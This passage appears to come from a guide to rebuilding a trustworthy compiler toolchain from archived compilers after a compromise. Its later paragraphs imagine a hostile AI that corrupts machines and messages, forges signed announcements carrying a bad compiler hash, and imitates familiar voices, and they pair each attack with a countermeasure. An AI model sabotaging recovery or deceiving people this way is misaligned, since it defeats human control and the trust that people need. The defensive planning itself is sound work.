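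Whether archived compilers are enough to restore a working toolchain depends on the outcome of the comparison. If the results agree, the team has a compiler it can use at once, subject to the conditions above. If they disagree and nobody can explain why, the archived compilers alone don't provide one the team can justify using, so it needs a seed-built compiler or a new one that people have written and read in full. In either case, the team also needs reviewed source code for everything it plans to build and machines it has reason to trust.

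An AI that is still active makes all of this harder. It can attack the machines that read the archived discs, the copies of the source code and the messages between sites. It can also easily cause disagreements by changing a single byte on one route, and the team loses time on every false alarm. Besides keeping the machines offline, the team should carry discs between sites by hand and repeat any odd result on fresh equipment before investigating it.

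The AI might also wait until the team has finished. Other people who want the clean compiler will need to know its hash. An AI that can forge signatures could send them an official-looking announcement with the hash of a corrupted compiler, and it could imitate a familiar voice on the radio or telephone. People who already have the hash on paper from a rehearsal can check the announcement against it. Everyone else would have to get the hash from a courier they know, or repeat the test with their own archived compilers.
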